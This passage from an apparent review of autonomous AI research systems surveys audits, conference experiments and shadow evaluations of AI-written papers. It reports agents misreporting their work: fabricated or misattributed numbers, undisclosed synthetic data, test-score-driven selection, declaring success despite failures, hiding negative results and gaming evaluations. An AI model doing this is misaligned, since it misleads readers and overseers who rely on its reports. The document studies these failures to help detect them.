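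The researchers chose this subject, the benchmarks and the rules for a valid solution. For example, they banned hidden use of automatic differentiation, which would have reintroduced backpropagation indirectly. Within those rules, the system extended the method from two categories to many and identified changes that made training more stable. The resulting networks correctly classified 96.7 per cent of handwritten digits in one standard test and 61.7 per cent of small photographs in another. The researchers then moved the best version to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, and prepared the new test environments.

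The researchers still had to correct errors in the system's draft. The system had written that the new method "significantly exceeds" a standard one, but after adding statistical analyses the researchers wrote that it performed on par. They removed several citations that did not support the text and added a missing citation to the original work on error diffusion. They inserted words equal to 17.5 per cent of the draft's length and deleted 10.7 per cent. These percentages are a poor guide to the importance of the edits, since replacing "exceeds" with "on par" takes only a few words but changes the finding.

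The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak reject and a weak accept. Nobody submitted the uncorrected draft, so we cannot know whether the reviewers would have noticed the overstated result.

| System and venue | Before the run | During the run | Before submission | After the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, version 2 (ICLR workshop, 2025) | Set the theme, revised the prompt, chose three ideas | Nothing reported | Picked the manuscripts; checked code and formatting | Withdrew the paper as planned |
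| Carl (ICLR Tiny Papers, 2025) | Not stated | Told the system to continue or stop; copied text from other models | Corrected citations; reviewed code and reran experiments; helped write the first paper | Withdrew the papers |
| Zochi (ACL main conference, 2025) | Named the research area | Nothing reported | Made figures; checked results and code; fixed minor errors | Wrote the reply to the reviewers |
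| The Agentic Scientist (ALIFE, 2026) | Chose the question, benchmarks and rules | Moved the method to a new field and set up the tests | Checked code, results and references; corrected claims | Revised the paper |

In all four cases, people checked the work before reviewers saw it, so these papers can't show how unchecked output would fare. They also differ in too many other ways to show whether more human work led to better reviews.

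### Reviewers' time and consent

The submissions to ICLR in 2025 also caused an ethical dispute. TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025) reports that several AI academics criticised Intology and Autoscience on social media. Reviewers work unpaid for the benefit of their field, and the critics objected that the companies had used this work to evaluate and promote their products.

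An ICLR spokesperson told TechCrunch that Sakana AI had informed the conference's leaders beforehand and obtained the reviewers' consent, whereas Intology and Autoscience had done neither. Sakana AI's experiment still required nine reviews. Consent is harder to arrange once anyone can generate papers cheaply, because a reviewer may agree to assess three such papers for an experiment but not an unlimited number.

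ICLR has since tightened its rules. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers and that authors must state how they used AI. He admitted that conferences usually can't detect such papers reliably. Aaron Schein, an organiser of the workshop that took part in Sakana AI's test, doubts that anyone can stop people from generating them.

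Reviewers also use AI, which makes peer review less reliable as a check by humans. Naddaf reported in *Nature* that the detection company Pangram Labs estimated that about 21 per cent of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely written by AI. If those reviews were spread at random, about half of all papers with three reviews would have received at least one. A language model may be assessing a paper that another language model wrote, even where the organisers believe that the reviewers are people.

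### Agents4Science

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, was explicitly created for AI authors and AI reviewers. It required an AI system to be the main author of each paper and allowed people as co-authors. The organisers' paper, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), reports 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete.

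Three language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) scored every complete paper from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers. Most of the accepted papers came from researchers using general-purpose models, and only one in six used a specialised research agent. The results are therefore better evidence about people working with ordinary language models than about end-to-end systems such as The AI Scientist.

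The conference's most useful contribution to the question of autonomy is its disclosure form. Authors stated who had done the work in each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. There were four possible answers:

- **A:** people did at least 95 per cent.
- **B:** people did 50 to 95 per cent.
- **C:** AI did 50 to 95 per cent.
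- **D:** AI did at least 95 per cent.

Papers with a D in every stage made up 23.3 per cent of submissions but only 14.9 per cent of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that people tended to be more involved in better work. They also report that AI did most of the work in every stage (C or D throughout) in 56.7 per cent of submissions and 55.3 per cent of accepted papers. These percentages make it possible to estimate the acceptance rates. The percentages for accepted papers fit a total of 47 rather than 48, so one accepted paper probably lacked a usable form. It is included in the last row of the table.

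| Disclosed contribution | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI did at least 95% in every stage | 59 | 7 | 12% |
| AI did most of the work in every stage, but less than 95% in at least one | about 84 | 19 | 23% |
| People did at least half of the work in one stage or more | about 110 | 22 | 20% |

Papers with almost no human contribution did worst, at 12 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for all the others together (41 of 194). A standard test for the difference between two proportions shows whether chance could explain this gap:

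z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, n₁ and n₂ are the corresponding numbers of submissions, and p is the overall acceptance rate of 19 per cent. The result is z ≈ 1.6. If disclosure were unrelated to acceptance, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in nine. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1 percentage point in favour of the nearly autonomous papers to 19 points against them. The data therefore suggest a benefit from human involvement but do not establish one.

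In the table, papers in which AI did most of the work throughout, with a modest human contribution, did at least as well as papers in which people led one or more stages. The table therefore provides no evidence that more human work is always better. If the pattern is real, the important difference is between a little human involvement and almost none. With so few accepted papers, chance could easily explain this too.

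The disclosures have other weaknesses. Authors estimated the percentages themselves, and some may have exaggerated the AI's share at a conference that celebrated AI authorship. The level of autonomy also wasn't randomly assigned. Authors who let a system do everything may have spent less time choosing a good topic or discarding bad drafts, in which case their papers would do worse even if human guidance during the research made no difference.

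Language models also made most of the rejections. They rejected 174 papers before any expert read them, while the later stage, which included human reviews, rejected 31. The gap in acceptance rates may therefore partly reflect the preferences of the three AI reviewers. Bianchi and colleagues had adjusted the reviewers' instructions using past ICLR papers and human scores, but the models still disagreed considerably. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3, and Gemini gave 4.2. On the 79 papers that experts also read, GPT-5 differed from the human score by 0.9 points on average and Gemini by 2.7, more than half the scale.

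The AI reviewers found real errors, such as a statistic that differed between the text and a table. But Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and technically flawless, while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had shown only the favourable results. The organisers have published the submissions, reviews and disclosure forms. Comparing the experts' scores across levels of disclosure would help separate human preferences from those of the models, but only for papers that had passed the AI screening.

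Authors tended to keep more control over hypotheses and experimental design, and to give the AI more freedom in analysis and writing. Their comments suggest why. Several complained that the models lacked creativity, and one wrote that the model struggled to go beyond the templates it was given. Others found that the models overstated results or produced faulty code. The division of labour therefore reflects where researchers trusted the models, which may not be where they were most reliable.

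References clearly needed more checking. The organisers' software searched the web for every cited work and flagged those it could not find. Only 111 papers, or about 44 per cent of the complete submissions, had no flagged references. By comparison, *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identified hallucinated references in about 300 of the nearly 18,000 papers at three major language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025, or less than 2 per cent.

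The true difference is probably smaller than the reported one. The ACL figure is a lower bound, because the researchers examined only suspicious citations and confirmed each case by hand. At Agents4Science, one failed search was enough to flag a paper, and the count included submissions that the conference later rejected. Even so, a missing reference is among the easiest errors to check for, and many of these papers were submitted with citations that the conference's software could not trace.

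## Audits of the code, data and claims behind autonomous papers

Reviewers who approve an AI-written manuscript rarely see the code that produced its numbers. Several groups have compared such manuscripts with the code and with logs of the system's commands, results and decisions. They found faults in the output of every system they examined, including papers that a conference had accepted.

### The 2024 version of The AI Scientist

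In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked the first version of The AI Scientist to research energy-efficient recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. Five of the 12 experiments it proposed failed because of coding errors, and many of those that ran gave misleading results.

In one case, the system tried to reduce energy use but increased the computing required. *AI Scientist in Practice*, a replication by Papoyan that kept to the original settings where possible, illustrates this kind of task. The system receives a short program that predicts film ratings by matrix factorisation. The program gives every user and every film a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to reduce the error. The system is prompted to make training more energy-efficient, for example by stopping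 it earlier or using shorter lists. A successful experiment would show lower energy use with little or no loss of accuracy.

The experiment that Beel and colleagues describe was supposed to reduce the use of computing resources. It used more of them, with better reported accuracy, which is what recommender research usually optimises. The program ran, so no error message prompted a repair. A reader could notice the contradiction if the manuscript included computing use as well as accuracy.

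The system also judged several well-known ideas to be novel, including micro-batching, a standard machine learning technique in which training examples are processed in small groups. Beel and colleagues blame the literature review, which relied on simple keyword searches. The manuscripts had a median of five citations, and only five of the 34 cited works dated from 2020 or later. Some manuscripts had missing figures, repeated sections or the placeholder text "Conclusions Here". More seriously, several contained numerical results that the system had made up.

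In Papoyan's replication, three of eight experiments failed. The system marked four of the five ideas he examined as new, but he judged all five to be already known, based on general knowledge of the field and not a systematic search. Papoyan was a student at the University of Siegen, and Beel's research group hosts his report, so the replication is not fully independent. Together the two studies recorded eight failures in 20 attempts, which is too small a sample to give a precise failure rate.

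These figures are for the 2024 system. Version 2's tree search, literature search and figure checks address several of these faults, but its developers still report incorrect code and inaccurate citations.

### Four pitfalls in two newer systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined version 2 of The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, an open-source system that can run with or without human feedback. They invented a task that could not have appeared in either system's training data. A program had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes, such as "accept if there are exactly three triangles". They used variations of this task to test for four pitfalls.

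**Inappropriate benchmark selection** means choosing test datasets that make a method look good. Luo and colleagues listed 20 datasets under meaningless names, in random order, with the best previous score for each, and asked the systems to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist tended to choose easy datasets when it was given the previous scores. It made 47 per cent of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18 per cent without the scores. This part of the test covered only experiment plans.

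**Data leakage** occurs when information from the test data influences training. To detect it, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels. A program that had learned the true rule perfectly would score only 80 or 70 per cent, so a higher score would suggest that it had seen the corrupted answers. The AI Scientist clearly exceeded this ceiling in four of 20 runs, three times with a perfect score. Its code showed that these scores arose because the system had replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. Luo and colleagues found no leakage in either system, but some of the papers did not disclose the substitution, so a reader would have taken the scores for results on the original test.

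**Metric misuse** means reporting a measure because it flatters the result. Luo and colleagues designed two equally suitable measures, one of which gives more weight to sequences with many different shapes:

shape-weighted accuracy = Σ CᵢIᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the number of different shapes in sequence i, and Iᵢ is 1 if the program classifies the sequence correctly and 0 otherwise. The other measure uses the number of different colours instead. Luo and colleagues could lower the score on either measure by corrupting the labels of sequences with four shapes or four colours. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the prompt listed first. The AI Scientist often reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and used measures of its own. Neither system seemed to select the more favourable score deliberately.

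**Post-hoc selection bias**, or selective reporting, means trying several methods on the test data and presenting only the best result. Even if five methods are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best will on average appear 1.16 standard deviations better than it is. Luo and colleagues gave each system's internal judge five completed experiments whose training, validation and test scores all produced the same ranking. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result.

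After Luo and colleagues altered the test scores by hand, Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked experiment 44 per cent of the time, down from 79 per cent, and The AI Scientist chose it 32 per cent of the time, down from 82 per cent. The AI Scientist chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results 49 per cent of the time, having never chosen it before. A system that ignored the test data would have kept its original preference, so this is strong evidence that test scores influence what these systems develop and report. The study doesn't show how much selection inflates the results of an ordinary paper, however, because the changes to the scores were artificial.

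In May 2026, news outlets reported these findings as a new study after Shah presented them at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in Vancouver. Library Learning Space (2026), which reposted the beginning of a *Science* article, notes that the results had already appeared as a preprint. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* went further than the preprint, saying that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. The preprint instead describes undisclosed synthetic data, and the reason given in Agent Laboratory's logs was to speed up training or prototyping.

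The developers did not dispute the main concern. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that the core findings were "worth taking seriously" and that current systems already come with warnings about human oversight. Jeff Clune said his team does not advocate publishing The AI Scientist's output as is.

### What developers saw in their own runs

Outside auditors usually start from finished papers, whereas developers also see the projects that never become papers. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, from the research group Lossfunk, describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea to a paper with a chain of six language-model agents. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that Agents4Science accepted. The researchers identified six recurring failure modes:

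- **Bias towards training-data defaults:** the agents fell back on familiar tools and methods even when the project called for others.
- **Implementation drift:** when the planned method proved difficult, the agents moved towards a simpler one.
- **Loss of memory and context:** over a long project, the agents lost track of earlier decisions and results.
- **Overexcitement:** the agents declared success despite obvious failures.
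- **Insufficient domain knowledge:** they lacked the expertise to recognise what mattered in the field.
- **Weak scientific taste:** they designed experiments that could not answer the question well.

Some of these faults are hard to detect from the manuscript alone. For example, an agent may replace a difficult method with an easy one without disclosing the change, then describe the easy one accurately. The paper may be correct but no longer test the original idea, and only someone who has the plan can tell.

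*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from an existing paper and its code and tries to improve the method. An automated reviewer scored the system's papers above those of earlier autonomous systems, but when its developers read the papers themselves, they found irrelevant citations and descriptions of additional experiments that the system had not run.

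### Matching each claim to the code

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSCORE*, checked papers one claim at a time. Their method, FabScore, uses a coding agent to extract every numerical result from a paper's tables and results section, along with the labels of its figures. The agent then looks for contradictions between the paper, the code and any saved results. If reading the files does not settle a claim, the agent runs the relevant experiment. Each claim receives one of six verdicts:

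- **Verified:** the code or its output supports the claim.
- **Data fabrication:** the program used different data from those in the paper.
- **Experiment fabrication:** the program carried out a different procedure.
- **Result fabrication:** the reported value differs from the one the experiment produced.
- **No code files:** the agent could not find relevant code.
- **Insufficient evidence:** there was some code, but not enough to decide.

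If a claim fits several kinds of fabrication, it is labeled with the first that applies, in the order of data, experiment and result. The word "fabrication" is misleading here, and "mismatch" is more accurate, because the label also covers honest programming mistakes, such as a wrongly implemented formula.

Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 papers with available code. Some came from three end-to-end systems: the 2024 version of The AI Scientist, MLR-Agent from 2025, and FARS from 2026. The rest were accepted and rejected papers from Agents4Science, where people could take part in the work. The fourth column of figures below leaves out the claims that FabScore could not check.

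| Source | Verified claims | Claims it could not check | Mismatched claims | Mismatches among checkable claims | Papers with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 14% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 55% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 37% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 64% | 81.5% |
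| FARS | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The accepted Agents4Science papers look better than they should in the third column because FabScore could check fewer than a third of their claims. More than a third of the claims it could check did not match.

The comparison does not support the idea that human involvement alone keeps claims accurate. FARS had by far the lowest mismatch rate without human feedback, while many Agents4Science papers had mismatches despite it. But the sources also differ in their models, topics and software. Chen and colleagues attribute FARS's result to better models and a more elaborate design. They attribute The AI Scientist's moderate rate to its human-written code templates and fixed datasets. In that system, people had already made many of the decisions that could have gone wrong.

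Most mismatches concerned the experiment itself. In almost half of these, the program used a simulated or fixed value where the paper described a real procedure. One Agents4Science paper, for example, reported that a method reached its goal in 85.5 per cent of trials, but the program had produced this figure by adding random variation to a preset rate of 85 per cent. One FARS paper reported an improvement of about 10 percentage points, although the saved results gave 2.2.

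FabScore's detections are reliable. Six researchers checked 144 mismatches that it had found in 30 papers and confirmed 142. They did not search for mismatches that it had missed, so the true rates may be higher. A version of FabScore using a different coding agent raised more false alarms, but people confirmed 270 of its findings in the same 30 papers. If the two agents counted claims in the same way, the version used for the table missed at least 128 real mismatches.

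Newer agents still make such errors. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 135 papers and used a language model to compare each paper with its code and logs. A paper failed this integrity check if it broke any of the rules for its topic, and 114 failed. GPT-6 Astra passed most often, with 11 of its 15 papers, but it also judged the papers.

To investigate these failures, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but came from the wrong run, measure or experiment. Searching the files for a reported number would therefore miss most of these errors, and in the sample it accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the misattributed numbers.

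Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that compares the context of a number in the paper with the context of possible sources in the files. People agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a claim that fails this check needs a human reader and shouldn't count as false. A second language model judged 30 of the papers and passed twice as many as the original judge. The count of 114 failures therefore depends heavily on the judge, although the finding that numbers often come from the wrong source is based on human labels.

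### Errors in the paper and errors in the files

A careful reader can find some faults without the code. Placeholder text and repeated sections are obvious, and a specialist may recognise an old idea or an irrelevant citation. Papoyan noticed that none of the five papers he read used statistical tests to show that its improvements were reliable. Readers can also look up references, as the Agents4Science organisers did, and compare numbers in the text with those in the tables.

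Chen and colleagues checked the AI reviews from Agents4Science for the 1,027 mismatches FabScore had found in the conference's papers and concluded that the reviewers had raised concerns about only 142. The reviewers caught about half of the data mismatches, a third of the result mismatches and a tenth of the experiment mismatches, usually because the paper contradicted itself. In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues likewise found that LLM reviewers accepted some fabricated papers.

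Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help a language model detect their four pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half with the pitfall and half without, and planted examples of the rarer ones by hand. The model was right 51 per cent of the time when it judged projects from the paper alone, no better than guessing, and 74 per cent of the time when it also had the logs and code.

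| Pitfall | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Even with all the files, the auditor wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a pitfall, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's warnings would be correct. Newer models may do better, at least with blatant cases. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), auditors from three model families flagged every known case in which an agent had gamed its evaluation, and people confirmed the reports.

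These experiments tested language models, so they don't show exactly what a human expert would catch, but an expert is also limited to what the files contain. Reviewers need the code to discover that a program used invented data, a fixed success rate or the wrong formula. To detect selective reporting, they need the logs of all the runs, since the code for the reported experiment may be flawless. Logs may also show that the agent knew about a problem. According to *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which examined 100 research tasks, agents often judged their results correctly but carried on regardless, and some concealed negative results.

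Few readers have time to search thousands of files, so some developers are building tools to help. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group of scientists looked for errors using the paper and code, while another could question an AI audit agent. One participant used the agent to discover that the program's numerical precision differed from the precision stated in the paper. Other systems keep a record from the start. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a network of agents that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them.

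Such records make it easier to find invented or misattributed numbers, but an experiment can be pointless even if its numbers are traceable. The energy-efficiency experiment could have passed an audit of all its numbers, yet a reader could see that it had failed just by comparing its aim with its result.

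## Open research questions given to agents without help

Judging whether a study has answered a research question requires knowing the question well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore asked researchers to grade AI-written papers on questions they had just spent months answering themselves. In this method, called shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public and writes its own paper without seeing the original. The original authors then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

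Shadow evaluations avoid some weaknesses of blind conference review. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers already know the problem in detail. Kirgis and colleagues also report all five of their runs, whereas a developer who submits papers to conferences can leave rejections unreported.

### Two unpublished questions

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the "personas" of language models, or stable patterns in their behaviour. The agent had to find out whether traits such as verbosity can be separated, measured and controlled by changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. It also had to test whether these changes affected a behaviour the agent had not trained directly.

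The other question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data without retraining for each table. Such models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the labelled examples they work from. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly. The detector could not use the correct answers for the new data, and it had to exploit something specific to this kind of model.

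The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate credits for graphics processors, and open access to the web. It could delegate work to subagents and was instructed to seek criticism from a reviewing subagent and three external AI review tools.

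The agents did all the engineering themselves. They searched the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People intervened three times, to fix a fault in OpenClaw, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators beforehand, nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

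The authors nevertheless rejected both papers. The personas paper received 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1, the lowest possible score. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre" and thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the TabPFN agent had concluded that no signal from inside the model could work after a few had failed. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow. The papers also exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

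Both reviewers thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The personas agent also made a potentially interesting discovery. Earlier research had shown that training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. The agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

### From reasonable hypotheses to weak papers

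Kirgis and colleagues used the agents' logs to identify five failure modes. One was poor judgment about what a top conference expects. The agents tested their ideas on small datasets, often synthetic or hand-picked, and dropped an idea as soon as a test failed. They started with their most ambitious hypotheses, so these early rejections left only the least interesting ones. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

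The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. In 15 rounds of review, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. The reviews may have contributed to this by listing the most serious faults alongside many minor ones.

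Both agents also failed to abandon an unpromising project and start again. The TabPFN agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left, but instead of trying a fundamentally different approach, it wrote a paper arguing that such a detector could not exist.

The agents also managed their resources badly. Buntz (2026), in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, reports that they spent only $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The fifth failure mode was instruction drift, in which the agents stopped following rules about paper length and exploration time over several days.

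The agents were more honest than many systems in earlier audits. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their findings look better. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case. Checking results carefully did not help the agents choose better experiments.

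### The limits of two case studies

Two rejections are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The reviewers were coauthors of the study, knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into a runaway superintelligence. They have published the reviews so that others can check their interpretation.

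The task may also have made the papers worse, because the agents had to submit something and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. This may explain why the TabPFN agent wrote up a negative result, but not why it stopped looking for a better approach with days left. The original authors had far more time and computing power, but the agents did not use all the resources they had.

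Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, to test whether Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw had caused the earlier problems. The new agent used a real dataset that had changed over time or between settings, whereas the Claude agents had relied mostly on synthetic changes. But its experiments were also too small, and it made no original contribution. It spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left.

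The similar failures suggest that the problem is not specific to one model. The choice of model and settings still matters, because two pilot runs of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning produced papers so poor that the team did not send them to the original authors. The team could not test Anthropic's stronger model, Fable 5, because the company limits that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

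### ScientistTwo and its automated reviewers

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict these results. It reports that a system from Google Cloud AI Research and the University of Waterloo succeeded on 86 of 107 research problems, with higher review scores than human-written papers accepted at leading conferences.

Each problem came from a published paper with its code. ScientistTwo lists the weaknesses of the paper's method, proposes ways to overcome them, and tests the most novel proposals on part of the benchmark. It then tests those that beat the published method on the full benchmark, refines the best one, runs ablation studies and writes a paper. An attempt counts as a success when it improves on the published result. The average improvement was 25.2 per cent, but the median was 7.7 per cent, because some very large gains pull up the average.

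An automated audit reran the code for 49 of the papers and reproduced all the reported scores. The gains may still be inflated, because ScientistTwo chooses the best of several ideas by their results on the full benchmark, then reports results on that same benchmark. Luo and colleagues tested for this post-hoc selection bias.

The claim about review scores needs more caution because both reviewers were AI systems. One of them, ScholarPeer, also reviews drafts during the run, and ScientistTwo revises its paper until ScholarPeer scores it at least 8 out of 10 or the permitted rounds run out. The other, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, is not used during the run. The counts below follow from the acceptance rates that Nam and colleagues report.

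| AI reviewer | Human papers it accepted | ScientistTwo papers it accepted | ScientistTwo acceptances as a share of all 107 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarPeer | 79 of 107 (74%) | 79 of 86 (92%) | 74% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 94 of 107 (88%) | 62 of 86 (72%) | 58% |

Only the reviewer that had helped shape ScientistTwo's papers accepted a larger share of them than of the human papers. The last column counts the 21 problems on which ScientistTwo produced no successful paper. This comparison is harsh on ScientistTwo because the human papers had also survived a selection process, and the comparison omits the projects their authors abandoned.

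The average scores show the same pattern. ScholarPeer gave ScientistTwo's papers 7.5 and the human papers about 6.6, while the Stanford reviewer gave ScientistTwo's papers 5.7 and the human papers about 5.8. The Stanford reviewer scored ScientistTwo's papers slightly higher than the human papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. But 64 of the 107 human papers were spotlight papers, which ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, had singled out as especially good. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that ScientistTwo has not reached that level.

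The revisions seem to have improved the papers at first and then tailored them to ScholarPeer's preferences. On the ICML problems, one round of revision raised the acceptance rate with both reviewers. A second round raised ScholarPeer's average score from 6.9 to 7.6, while the Stanford reviewer's average fell from 5.8 to 5.7.

Automated scores are somewhat informative. The Stanford reviewer rated the ICML spotlight papers above the other human papers, and it rejected every paper it assessed from seven earlier AI systems. But in the shadow evaluations it recommended accepting early drafts, even though experts rejected the finished papers. Its scores may help rank papers by how convincing they look, but they can't establish that a paper would satisfy a specialist.

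### A community of agents

In a larger experiment described by Maier, people gave agents topics and let them choose the questions. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for sharing and discussing preprints, led the study with researchers from MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich and other institutions. Over 12 weeks in 2026, agents from 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies. Most of the experiments used language models small enough for others to rerun the work.

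The people in charge provided computers, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The laboratories themselves reported how closely they followed these rules. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) notes that nobody has fully verified those reports and that the study has not yet passed peer review.

Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' studies with similar human preprints, with authorship hidden. The Russian technology site iXBT lists the average scores out of 10 in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026).

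| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Fit between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Other results from the same study cast doubt on the agents' high marks for rigour and careful claims. The Gemini judges read only the text. When an agent turned reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data, 77 of 156 major criticisms overturned a paper's main conclusion. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 per cent presented this as proof that there was no effect. Nguyen had found much the same error in the TabPFN paper. Ahmad and colleagues also tested 21 configurations of text-only AI judges, and all failed a basic check that used text with its words scrambled.

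The agents' overall advantage over people came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. The procedure may have improved the work, but the laboratories also chose their own models, topics and budgets, so the comparison does not isolate the procedure's effect.

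Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) says the study shows that agents still need human guidance. The novelty scores fit that conclusion but do not test it, because they compare agents with people rather than guided agents with unguided ones. People did have to decide afterwards which results deserved attention.

The difference in novelty was much larger in a separate comparison of research on continual learning, in which a model has to learn new things without losing what it has already learned. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers from major conferences. Ninety per cent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or phenomenon, compared with 20 per cent of the agent studies. Seventy-six per cent of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing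 one, compared with 11 per cent of the agent studies.

Part of this gap comes from selection, since conferences favour papers with new methods and nobody had filtered the agent studies in the same way. The agents also worked differently, usually stopping once they had diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves. When people and agents asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

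In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader and explored fewer alternatives.

### Adapting methods and discovering rules

Agents can also succeed at research tasks without inventing anything. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a model's training. Each task started from a working but deliberately poor solution, and a verifier scored the agent's improvements relative to an expert's solution. Every model attempted every task three times, with 2 to 12 hours per attempt.

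Most attempts produced working improvements. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues found that the strongest and weakest models differed by 0.24 in average score but only 0.12 in best score. Weaker models could often find a good solution but did so less reliably.

Li and colleagues then used LLM judges to look for new methods in each model's best solution to each task. Only three of the 252 solutions qualified as novel. The rest mainly adapted or combined established techniques. This is limited evidence that the models lack creativity, because the tasks rewarded performance and a good engineer would also try known techniques first. It does show that a high score on such a task is poor evidence of whether an agent can invent a method.

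Records of earlier attempts usually helped an agent keep useful discoveries, but they could also preserve a wrong conclusion or lead the agent to stick with a mediocre solution. When agents carried experience from one task to another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093 and Gemini-3.1-Pro's fell by 0.017.

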